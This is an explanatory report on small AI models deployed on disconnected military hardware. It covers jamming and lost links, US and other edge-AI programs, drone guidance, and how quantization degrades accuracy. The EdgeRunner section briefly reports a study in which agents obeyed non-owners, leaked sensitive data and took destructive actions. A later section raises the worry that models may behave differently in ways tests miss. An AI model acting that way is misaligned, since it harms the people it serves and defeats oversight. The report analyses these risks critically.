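# Reliability of small AI models on military devices cut off from the network

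## Cut-off units and the models they can carry

An edge model is an AI model that runs on hardware a military unit carries or keeps nearby, such as a laptop, a drone or a server in a vehicle, without calling a distant data center. Armed forces want edge models because units near the front often lose their connection to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which normally run in data centers. Some edge models are language models, which answer questions and summarize reports. Others are image-recognition models, which pick out vehicles or people in a camera feed. Both kinds have to fit into limited memory, so engineers choose small models or compress larger ones. Both also make errors that nobody outside the unit can catch while the connection is down.

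### How a unit loses contact

Military writers call this condition DDIL, for denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited communications. A unit may have no link at all, a link that keeps failing, one that comes and goes, or one that carries very little data. The wording varies slightly. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, by the US Army and British defense researchers Chan, Santry and Hawkins, uses "degraded" for the second word. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts with "disconnected", and *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) shortens the term to DIL. The range of conditions matters more than the wording, because a link that can't carry video may still carry a typed question and its answer.

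Jamming is the most familiar reason units get cut off. A jammer overpowers or confuses an enemy's radio signals, according to the U.S. Army's *Northern Strike Brings Electromagnetic Warfare to the Front Lines*, an account of an exercise in Michigan. One participant told the National Guard that jamming had left an attacking force unable to coordinate, so a smaller force held its position. In Ukraine both sides jam radio and satellite links, and according to CSIS they often sever the connection between frontline units and their headquarters. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that jamming of control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but that the video feed, which the pilot steers by, remains an acute weakness. A drone can therefore still receive commands after its pilot has lost sight of the target, which is one reason to put an image-recognition model on the drone.

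Distance and terrain can cut a link without any enemy action. *Resiliency by Retrograded Communication* (2020) points out that tactical radios and satellite terminals need a nearly straight, clear path between sender and receiver, which a hill or a few concrete walls will block. *Facultative Swarming* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, adds that in buildings, underground or behind terrain, no single network layout is certain to connect the whole team throughout a mission.

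Damaged infrastructure tends to cause longer outages. Chan and colleagues distinguish temporary jamming, which a unit can often counter by changing frequency or rerouting its traffic, from the destruction of critical equipment, which requires replacement hardware or entirely new routes. They also observe that soldiers often do not realize their handheld radios are impaired. A unit may therefore work from old information for some time before anyone notices.

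Sometimes a unit keeps radio silence even though its link works, because transmitting can reveal its position. *Facultative Swarming* reports that an enemy who only listens can detect the radio link between an operator and a group of robots, locate it, and identify the type of controller from its emissions. Command posts have the same problem on a larger scale. CSIS cites the Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, near Kherson, as evidence of how quickly an attacker can find and destroy a command post that has revealed itself. Unlike with the other causes of lost contact, commanders can plan for radio silence by settling beforehand who may decide what while the unit is out of contact.

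A unit can also lose its connection because the company that owns the network cuts it off, as happened in the war in Ukraine. Both armies came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which resists jamming well. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, many of which Russian troops had been using without permission. The Polish research center OSW (2026) reported that Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days. A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) that the Russians had "lost their ability to control the field". Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected slower communications and trouble with drone feeds, but no collapse of command, because the troops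 still had radio networks and fiber-optic cable behind the lines. The operator was a party to the fighting and Kolomychenko was writing less than three weeks after the cutoff, so neither account settles how serious the effect was. They could both be right if voice and short messages still got through but heavier traffic did not.

In October, SpaceX limited some Starlink services in Ukraine without warning, and Ukrainian units canceled drone missions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). One corps said the connection could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of 110 to 120 km/h. A drone would travel roughly 300 to 670 meters in that time before its operator regained control. *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), from the Ukrainian defense news site Militarnyi, attributed the limits to a White House request,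 while Reuters said the reason was unclear.

### What the link supplied

Soldiers use the word reachback for getting help, data or checking from people and computers outside the forward area. In general military usage it also covers forces and equipment. For someone working with an AI model, reachback normally supplies:

- a stronger model, running in a data center, for questions that the local one handles badly;
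- live data, such as the positions of friendly units, fresh imagery and weather;
- specialists, for instance a surgeon, a linguist or a bomb-disposal engineer;
- a second opinion on an answer that looks doubtful, or on one that looks fine and is wrong.

Losing the first three makes errors more likely. Losing the second opinion means that an error, once made, tends to stand.

Chan and colleagues give a small example of a model being used to replace lost live data. A platoon leader has to report the platoon's position to a commander every minute. If some reports fail to get through, or the platoon is keeping radio silence, the commander's information goes out of date. Software could then estimate where the platoon probably is from its last known position and likely movements. The estimate may well be better than nothing, but it takes the place of a report on the map, and a commander who cannot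 tell the difference may use it to direct fire or reinforcements.

The argument for edge models is that they preserve some capability during such gaps. A radar that classifies an incoming drone itself does not have to wait for a distant command post, and it sends less data that an enemy could intercept or trace. CSIS presents this as a way to make centralized command more resilient, not to replace it.

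### How a model produces an answer

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The model converts its input into numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the products, and passes the results through many layers of similar operations to produce an output. If a model reliably gives the weight of a certain tank, it is because training has adjusted a great many parameters so that together they tend to produce that figure after that question. The model does not store the weight in its own entry the way a database would.

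Training a model takes large amounts of data and computing power and normally happens in data centers. Edge hardware runs the finished model on new input, which is called inference. The model's parameters usually stay the same until someone installs an update.

A language model works on tokens, the basic units of text, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising*, 2025). The model first converts the question into tokens. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the software adds one of the likely candidates to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose parameters anyone may download, has 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

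The software usually picks words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant which military documents it could usefully summarize. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got additional suggestions for no apparent reason. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for any military use.

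An image detector starts from the brightness and color values of the pixels. Its early layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and whole shapes. The detector outputs candidate boxes, each with a position in the image, a label from a fixed list (such as "truck" or "tank") and a score between 0 and 1. Software then removes duplicate boxes and discards those that score below a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more targets. If the list has no label for a new type of vehicle, the detector will either miss the vehicle or give it another label from the list.

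A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support. The model generates text token by token without checking it against the world, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 boxes it scores at 0.9 are correct. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on summer photographs has to find the same vehicles in snow.

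### What fits on which machine

To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters must sit in the device's working memory. The minimum follows from a short calculation: the number of parameters, times the bits that each one occupies, divided by eight to give bytes. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 20.9 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for a model that nobody has compressed, they need

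20.9 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = about 42 GB,

which is more than most laptops have. Quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits at some cost in precision, reduces this sharply. At an average of 4.25 bits the sum is

20.9 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = about 11 GB.

The published file is somewhat larger, at 12.8 GiB (13.7 GB), because OpenAI stored only part of the model at 4.25 bits per parameter. The model is a "mixture of experts". Each layer has 32 blocks, called experts, which hold most of the parameters, and the model uses only four of them for each token. The layers that contain the experts have 19.12 billion parameters, which take up about 10.2 GB at 4.25 bits. If the remaining 1.8 billion stay at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB, and the total roughly matches the published size. The design saves computation, since only 3.6 billion parameters are active for each token, but it doesn't save memory, because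 the next token may need different experts and so all 20.9 billion have to be loaded.

Besides its parameters, a language model needs memory for its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far and grows with the length of the text. For gpt-oss-20b, the dimensions that OpenAI gives imply a cache of about 3 GiB for the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, if the cache uses 16-bit numbers. Together with the parameters, that makes 15.8 GiB. The model does run on machines with as little as 16 GB, as OpenAI states, but such a machine could hardly hold a full-length document and an operating system in memory at the same time. A soldier who wants to question the model about a thick manual may have to give it the text in pieces.

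The same arithmetic gives a rough maximum model size for each class of hardware. The memory ranges below are estimates for common commercial equipment in late 2026, not military specifications. The model sizes assume 4.25 bits per parameter and that the parameters can take up to half the memory on a phone or drone module, where other software needs the rest, and up to three quarters on other hardware.

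| Hardware | Typical memory | Largest language model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Drone module | 4–16 GB | about 4–15 billion parameters |
| Phone | 8–16 GB | about 7–15 billion |
| Laptop | 16–64 GB | about 22–90 billion |
| Vehicle server | 64–128 GB | about 90–180 billion |
| Field data node (a transportable rack with four to eight AI processors) | 320–640 GB | about 450–900 billion |

These limits consider only memory, and in practice people often run smaller models for speed and battery life. Abstreiter and colleagues tested language models on two small boards with 8 GB each, a Raspberry Pi 5 and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, and found even models with fewer than 10 billion parameters demanding for such hardware. They left out older boards because some had run out of memory in many experiments and others were too slow. At the upper end, OpenAI's larger model has 116.8 billion parameters,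 takes up 60.8 GiB, and fits on a single 80 GB processor of the kind a vehicle server might hold.

By contrast, image detectors are rarely too large for the device's memory, even on a cheap drone. Many have between a few million and tens of millions of parameters, and one with 50 million takes up only 100 MB at 16 bits per parameter. They are limited more by how many frames per second the chip can process and how much power that takes.

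Units can therefore be cut off to different degrees. A headquarters with a field data node can lose every outside link and still run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the size Abstreiter and colleagues gave for leading models in early 2025. A squad a few kilometers away can use that model only over a local radio link, which an enemy can also jam. When that link fails, the squad has only the models on its phones and laptops, and a drone in flight has only what is on board.

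A model on a cut-off device can go wrong in several ways. Compression may have changed answers that the original model got right, and a model so small may never have contained the fact a soldier asks for. What it learned in training may be out of date. The camera may show weather, damage or camouflage unlike anything in the training images. Heat may slow the processor, or a fault may corrupt a stored number. An enemy who captures one device can study its model and look for inputs that fool all the others. In each case the output may look normal, and until the link returns, only the people on the spot can notice that it is wrong.

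## What armed forces are putting on tactical networks

In Ukraine, attack drones that have lost contact with their pilots already use onboard image recognition to reach their targets. Language models for cut-off units are at an earlier stage. The best-documented efforts are American, and most are prototypes, pilot programs or products that a service is still evaluating. Some of the evidence comes from officers who used a system in an exercise, but much comes from the companies that sell the software.

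| Effort | Main tasks | Runs on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard guidance for attack drones | Holding on to a target after the link fails | A small computer on the drone | Regular combat use |
| ULTRA (US Army) | Speech translation | Equipment that needs no network | In soldiers' hands |
| Next Generation Command and Control (US Army) | Maps, fire missions, supply, planning | Servers in vehicles and command posts, handheld devices | Prototype in two divisions; first layers going to a corps |
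| EdgeRunner's assistant and WarClaw | Searching documents, drafting, routine staff work | Laptops and workstations | Released; contracts and trials with several services |
| Special Operations Command Pacific with AWS | Data analysis, staff tasks | Small server clusters near the front | Pilot |
| Project Dynamis (US Marine Corps) | Sharing sensor and targeting data | Phones, radios and drones | Trials |

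### The US Army's new command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to put the Army's maps, supply figures and fire missions into one shared system. It has four layers: transport (radios and satellite terminals), infrastructure (servers), data, and applications. Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the software foundation with the Army. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies a one-year total of $93.6 million to write applications for it, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

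To keep working without the cloud, the system relies on servers that travel with the troops. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, describe how the 4th Infantry Division used them in Colorado in May. Some vehicles, called hubs, carry servers and run applications locally. Others, called spokes, open those applications over a local link. The main hub was the division commander's Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle. Commanders also used AI tools to help recognize targets, forecast supply needs and plan missions.

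The clearest account of a unit losing its link comes from a February exercise in which soldiers had to find a simulated jammer without a satellite feed and destroy it with mortars. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) quotes Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, whose squadron was "essentially cut off from the division's cloud". Scott said the squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks, and that data flowed both ways again once the link returned. This is a favorable account from the military itself, and it covers maps and data feeds, not whether any AI model gave right answers.

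Progress has been uneven. The first exercise in the series ran only on local hardware, and the second added the cloud (Anduril, *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2*, 2025). At the third, the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, but its commander told The Washington Times (2025) that the software for one planned firing test was "not quite ready".

In September 2026, III Armored Corps became the first unit to start replacing its old network with NGC2. An Army official said the corps was getting only the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). It therefore has the radios and servers but not yet the data and applications that would make AI tools useful. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was to start receiving software for the full system in October. The head of the formation responsible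 for fielding said the pace after that depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

### Small server clusters in the Pacific

Distance is a problem for Special Operations Command Pacific even when nobody is jamming its communications. Its headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data center, and data may also pass through Tampa or Washington before reaching troops. Bala Selvam, who became the command's chief technical officer in early 2025, explains the remedy in Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*.

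Selvam first asked senior leaders in the Pacific to list everything they expected people to do. He had guessed hundreds of tasks, but there were about ten. He then took away the staff's computers and returned each piece of software only when someone could name the task that needed it. He says this nearly got him fired. The method suits small models because developers can train and test a model much more thoroughly on ten known tasks than on whatever a user might ask.

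Selvam and Joshua Hobgood of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, planned server clusters that would each support a battalion. These would replace larger clusters meant for divisions of 20,000 or more troops. They would need less power, and the planners hope they would be harder to target. The intended scale is a little unclear, because Defense One puts a battalion at "a few thousand troops" and later calls the clusters brigade-sized.

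Hobgood said the design assumed that "up to the point of a conflict scenario, there will be connectivity". Most of the inference would happen in Amazon's cloud, and tools at the edge would send data back so that the system could keep learning. A unit that trains this way gets used to the cloud model's answers. When war starts and the link fails, the unit has to rely on a smaller local model whose mistakes it has had less chance to learn. Selvam and Hobgood later concluded that models could use much less power and computing and still be useful to troops in the field. Such models would ease the problem if units also practiced with them.

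The project is still a pilot, and Defense One gives no measured results. It reports that some of the new workflows were used in the US war on Iran, but the example it quotes, from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, is about a central platform for collecting data, not a model running near the front.

### The Marines and networks without a cloud

The Marine Corps formally established Project Dynamis in September 2025 to speed up its part in the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, according to *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025). That plan depended heavily on the cloud. Col. Jason Quinter, an earlier leader of Dynamis, said in 2024 that the plan would not succeed without it.

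In July 2026 the software company Ditto announced that the US Marine Corps' Project Dynamis would evaluate its software for sharing data without a central server. Many systems send data between two devices through a server, so two marines standing next to each other may be unable to share a map if the server is out of reach. Ditto's software passes data directly between devices over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or military radios that relay one another's traffic, according to Intelligence Community News' *USMC evaluates Ditto for Project Dynamis*. The software does not answer questions itself, but it could let a marine with only a phone reach an AI model on a nearby server.

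Ditto says it has experimented with US special operations and Nordic forces. The US Marine Corps describes work on using data from Maven, its AI-supported targeting and mapping system, at lower levels of command when links are denied or degraded. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports difficulty establishing whether any of the project's tests had cut the connection to the cloud.

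### EdgeRunner and WarClaw

EdgeRunner AI, a company founded by US veterans, makes an assistant that runs on the user's own device. EdgeRunner AI (2025) says that in September 2025 it gave Pentagon users a free trial version, which had a model small enough to run on a consumer laptop and included specialized agents for logistics, combat medicine and combat arms. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps, for example by opening files and running other programs.

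The company founded by Tyler Saltsman released an agent called WarClaw in April 2026. It searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, drafts briefings and works with Microsoft Office programs. Saltsman told Defense One (*Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*) that the agent cannot choose its own strategy for a task without the operator's permission, and that people can audit what it did.

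Saltsman contrasts WarClaw with agents built on the big commercial models. The same article cites a March 2026 study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere ran Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model Kimi inside OpenClaw, a software framework for agents. The agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the computer. But WarClaw also uses OpenClaw, according to James (2026) in *EdgeRunner Launches WarClaw Agentic AI & Decision Support*. If WarClaw behaves better, the improvement must come from EdgeRunner's model and whatever restrictions the company has added, and the public evidence for those comes from EdgeRunner itself.

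EdgeRunner has contracts or research agreements with US Special Operations Command and with the school that trains Army special forces. It is also working with the Navy on software for submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin and the Army on NGC2. HSToday's *U.S. Navy Approves EdgeRunner AI for Sensitive Military Ops* reports that the Navy has cleared EdgeRunner's operating software for secret-level data. That clearance concerns data security and does not guarantee that the model's answers are right.

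In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the Army's AI Integration Center announced another model, EdgeRunner-Camo, for computers with no outside connection. They fine-tuned it partly on data from CamoGPT, an Army assistant that thousands of people reportedly use each day (DefenseScoop, 2026). The company says the model cut error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army benchmarks (Intelligence Community News, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*). The partners created those benchmarks themselves.

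### Narrower tools

Some offline tools do only one job. The Army Research Laboratory has given soldiers ULTRA, which translates spoken military jargon into other languages without a network. A version for ships is in development, and the Office of Naval Research's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* repeats the laboratory's view that working offline does not reduce accuracy. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) presents MATE, a research prototype that looks up passages in a reference manual to support decisions in air combat.

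The U.S. Army's Project ARIA is developing a "model armory" for units. According to the Army's *Harnessing AI for the future*, soldiers would describe what they need and receive a model ready for use in denied environments.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Onboard guidance is the form of edge AI used most in combat. Usually, the pilot steers by the video feed until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. The drone's software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep the match in the center. If the link breaks, as it often does when a drone drops low behind trees or buildings, the drone continues by itself. At 100 km/h, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. Without the link, the pilot cannot correct the software if it switches from a vehicle to a similar shape beside it during that time.

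Ukrainian forces have used such guidance in combat since at least 2024. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This is a rough field estimate, not a controlled comparison, but it helps explain why both sides want the technology.

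Other drones use image detectors to choose targets themselves. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets, and that it carried a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The pilot of a tracking drone has seen the target before the link fails, but on a drone that chooses its own targets, a wrong label from the detector can start an attack on something no person has looked at.

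### Britain, France and China

In May 2025, the British Army tried ASGARD in Estonia, a targeting network that links sensors, AI software and attack drones. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral AI on infrastructure under French control. The agreement secures access to the models but does not by itself supply them to soldiers.

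Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a model for military questions and intelligence work. They started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which the American company Meta had released for download, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said its terms did not allow this. The researchers described ChatBIT in a paper, which is not evidence that Chinese units carry such a model.

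### Where the base models come from

Like many American developers, ChatBIT's makers started from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on military text. Defense companies usually do this because training a capable language model from nothing is very expensive. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Legion Intelligence's Centurion III, a laptop-sized system, switches from cloud models to a local one when it loses its connection. The local model can be gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 4 or Nvidia's Nemotron 3, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026).

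A downloaded model keeps working if its developer goes out of business or objects to the customer, but the developer loses most of its control over how people use the model. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its military contracts would not permit fully autonomous weapons, because those would need models on edge hardware. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-20b for download, and a contract for OpenAI's services does not stop someone from running that model on a laptop.

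Fine-tuning changes only part of what a model has learned. If the base model is weak at a language or has learned something false, the military version may well have the same fault. Two products with different names may also share a base model and make some of the same mistakes, so a unit that uses one to check the other catches fewer errors than it expects.

### Limits on Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and US forces have little room to use them. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended much broader limits that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The recommendation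 is not binding, but a company hoping to sell to the Pentagon has good reason to prepare in case it becomes a rule.

A report by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China deals mainly with American businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but two of its concerns also apply to military devices. The chairs argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss. They also warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A procurement officer would therefore have to trace a product's base model rather than rely on the supplier's nationality.

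A model on a disconnected laptop cannot send a soldier's questions to Beijing, which is a common worry. But it could still show unwanted behavior learned in training, and a cut-off unit would have difficulty noticing it.

The chairs acknowledge that excluding Chinese models has a drawback. They found that no American open-weight model offers the performance buyers want at a price competitive with Chinese models, and they called for building one. Until then, American military developers mostly choose among models from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta, with Mistral as an allied option. The best permitted model for a particular task and memory limit may be worse than the best one available, and some of the errors a unit sees will come from the exclusion of Chinese models rather than the size of its hardware.

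### Whether small models are enough

People who build or buy edge systems increasingly say that small models are good enough. In May 2025, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which has several Pentagon contracts, was cautious. He said in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* that "maybe" a smaller model on a laptop could speed up planning, without anyone having to haul a data center to the Pacific islands. By late 2025, Saltsman claimed "GPT-5 level performance entirely on-device" in EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT 5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*. That claim rests on the company's own military tests, and newer frontier models have since overtaken GPT-5.

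Other sources emphasize what large servers still provide. Heininger (2025) wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that there were no algorithms in foxholes yet. The article cites Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, as saying that computing and storage hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Tucker reports in *Smaller, easier, smarter* that special operations units already use generative AI heavily for jobs such as allocating resources, but that their tools typically run in the cloud. Johansson and Riihonen studied Microsoft's cloud services and judged summarizing and drafting ready for military applications, but had severe concerns about access and security.

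This disagreement is partly about hardware and partly about tasks. A server in a Stryker and a phone in a soldier's pocket both count as edge devices, but the server may hold a model more than ten times as large. On tasks, the most useful evidence comes from Col. Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. After a training rotation in April 2026, he told reporters that language models had helped his staff send out a first warning order in under half an hour. AI also processed more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days.

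But the brigade did not use the models to work out courses of action (alternative plans for a battle). Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes Bell as saying that the models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The article does not say whether the models ran on the brigade's own computers, so it doesn't show what a small model can do. It does suggest that a commander should decide task by task what to give a model, even when the network is up.

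## What is lost when a model is stored in fewer bits

A compressed variant is a deployable version of an original model, called the parent model, and is defined by its number format, conversion software and target chip. The most common way to make one is quantization, which rounds the model's weights (the parameters that multiply the inputs to each layer) to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits rarely hurts performance, and a well-made 4-bit variant of a large model often performs nearly as well as its parent. Below 4 bits, the losses grow quickly, especially in small models.

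### How the rounding works

Quantization software splits the weights of a layer into blocks, often of 32, 64 or 128. For each block it computes a scale, which is the distance between neighboring allowed values. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for N bits:

scale = largest absolute weight ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

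stored integer = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = stored integer × scale

At 4 bits the divisor is 2³ − 1 = 7, so the stored integers run from −7 to 7. The device keeps these integers and one scale per block. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by its block's scale and computes with the result.

In a block of six weights, the largest of which is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The weight 0.23 becomes 2.3 after division, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.20. If the largest weight were 3.50 instead, the scale would rise to 0.50, and 0.23 would round to zero.

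| Original weight | Stored (scale 0.10) | Restored | Error | Stored (scale 0.50) | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| −0.41 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| −0.17 | −2 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.70, or outlier of 3.50 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 7 | 3.50 | 0.00 |

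The outlier is unchanged, but the average error of the other five weights rises from 0.026 to 0.146, and three of them are rounded to zero. Language models contain such outliers, so simple rounding can badly damage a model.

Smaller blocks help because an outlier affects only its own block, but they need more scales. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" format takes 4.25 bits per weight. With blocks of 32, it takes 4.5. Some formats also shift the grid of allowed values when a block's weights are not centered on zero, and others space the values unevenly, placing more of them where weights are common. Two files labeled "4-bit" can therefore contain quite different approximations of the same parent model.

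*Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) describes two popular methods that do more than round each weight to the nearest value. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error so far. AWQ finds the channels with the largest activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. It scales up the weights in those channels before rounding, so that they lose proportionally less precision.

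### Variants of quantization

Most people quantize a model after it has been trained. This takes little computing power, and anyone who has downloaded the model can do it. The alternative is to simulate quantization during training. At each step, the software computes the model's output with rounded weights, then applies the correction to a full-precision copy of the weights. Training gradually finds weights that still work after rounding, but this requires training data and far more computing power.

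OpenAI ran the last stage of training gpt-oss with the expert weights already in their 4.25-bit format. A company that fine-tunes the model at higher precision and then simply rounds those weights again may lose some of the benefit of that last stage.

Developers also choose whether to round only the weights or the activations too. If they round only the weights, the arithmetic stays at higher precision, and the model runs faster because fewer bytes move out of memory. On a processor built for inference, Maskey and colleagues measured 190 tokens per second from a 4-billion-parameter model at 4.25 bits, against 89 at 16 bits. Rounding the activations as well lets a chip calculate with small integers throughout. Image detectors on drones commonly use 8 bits for both, and any loss of accuracy can occur mainly on rarely seen types of vehicle.

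Rounding activations to 4 bits is riskier than rounding only the weights. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 85.6% on a set of competition-style math problems at 16 bits. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits largely preserved that score, and so did rounding the weights, activations and key-value cache to 8 bits. Rounding all three to 4 bits lowered the score to 66.4%.

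Mixed precision gives more bits to the parts of a model that rounding damages most. *Where Bits Matter in World Model Planning* (2026) reports tests of a model that plans by predicting the results of actions. The model succeeded as often at 8 and 6 bits as at 16, but never at 3. At 4 bits, success depended on which parts kept full precision. The encoder, which converts the input into the model's internal numbers, seemed to matter most. But the experiments were small, and the mixed 4-bit version took up twice as much memory as the uniform one, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra bits.

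### The quantization sample

GPTQ and AWQ both need a quantization sample, typically a few hundred short texts that the software runs through the model before rounding. The software uses the sample to find which weights affect the output most, without training the model on it. It then preserves those weights more accurately at the expense of others. If soldiers later ask about things unlike those in the sample, the answers may depend on the weights that lost the most accuracy.

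The choice of calibration sample can greatly affect accuracy at low precision. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, to 3 bits. Its average accuracy was 28% when the sample was Wikipedia text and 65% when it was worked math solutions that the model had written itself. Training with quantization in the loop brought accuracy to 68%, compared with 73% for the original model. Zhao and colleagues found that a small sample also does harm, at least with GPTQ at 3 and 2 bits.

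At 4 bits the choice of sample seems to matter less. Chimoto and colleagues compared eight settings for the sample on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in ten languages. Their main measure was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Multilingual samples generally gave lower perplexity than English alone. On a knowledge test in several languages, though, one of the best of them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score only from 48.90% to 50.45%, each with a margin of error of about one point. Swahili text with GPTQ and French text with AWQ did slightly worse than English on that model. Both had produced a narrow range of activations, and they likely did worse because the software later clipped values outside that range.

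Most ready-made variants use general English text as the sample. A military developer could instead use old situation reports and maintenance logs, which contain abbreviations and grid coordinates. The studies above used web pages, encyclopedia articles, math and code, so it's unclear how much a military sample would help.

### Losses by bit width and model size

Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text after compressing several models with GPTQ:

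| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.72 | 6.80 | 1,889.54 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5.19 | 6.71 | 792.32 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.10 | 4.25 | 4.99 | 27.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.09 | 8.86 | 9.66 | 38.03 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.84 | 4.08 | 4.86 | 1,079.31 |

Going from 16 to 4 bits does little harm to most of these models, but going from 3 to 2 bits ruins all of them. A model with a perplexity of 1,890 can hardly produce a sentence. Zhao and colleagues' improved method lowers LLaMA2-7B's perplexity to 225 at 2 bits, which is still useless. Larger models generally degrade less, but Mixtral, the largest in the table, degraded almost as badly as the smallest. The conversion method also matters. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B had a perplexity of 6.80 with AWQ instead of 8.86.

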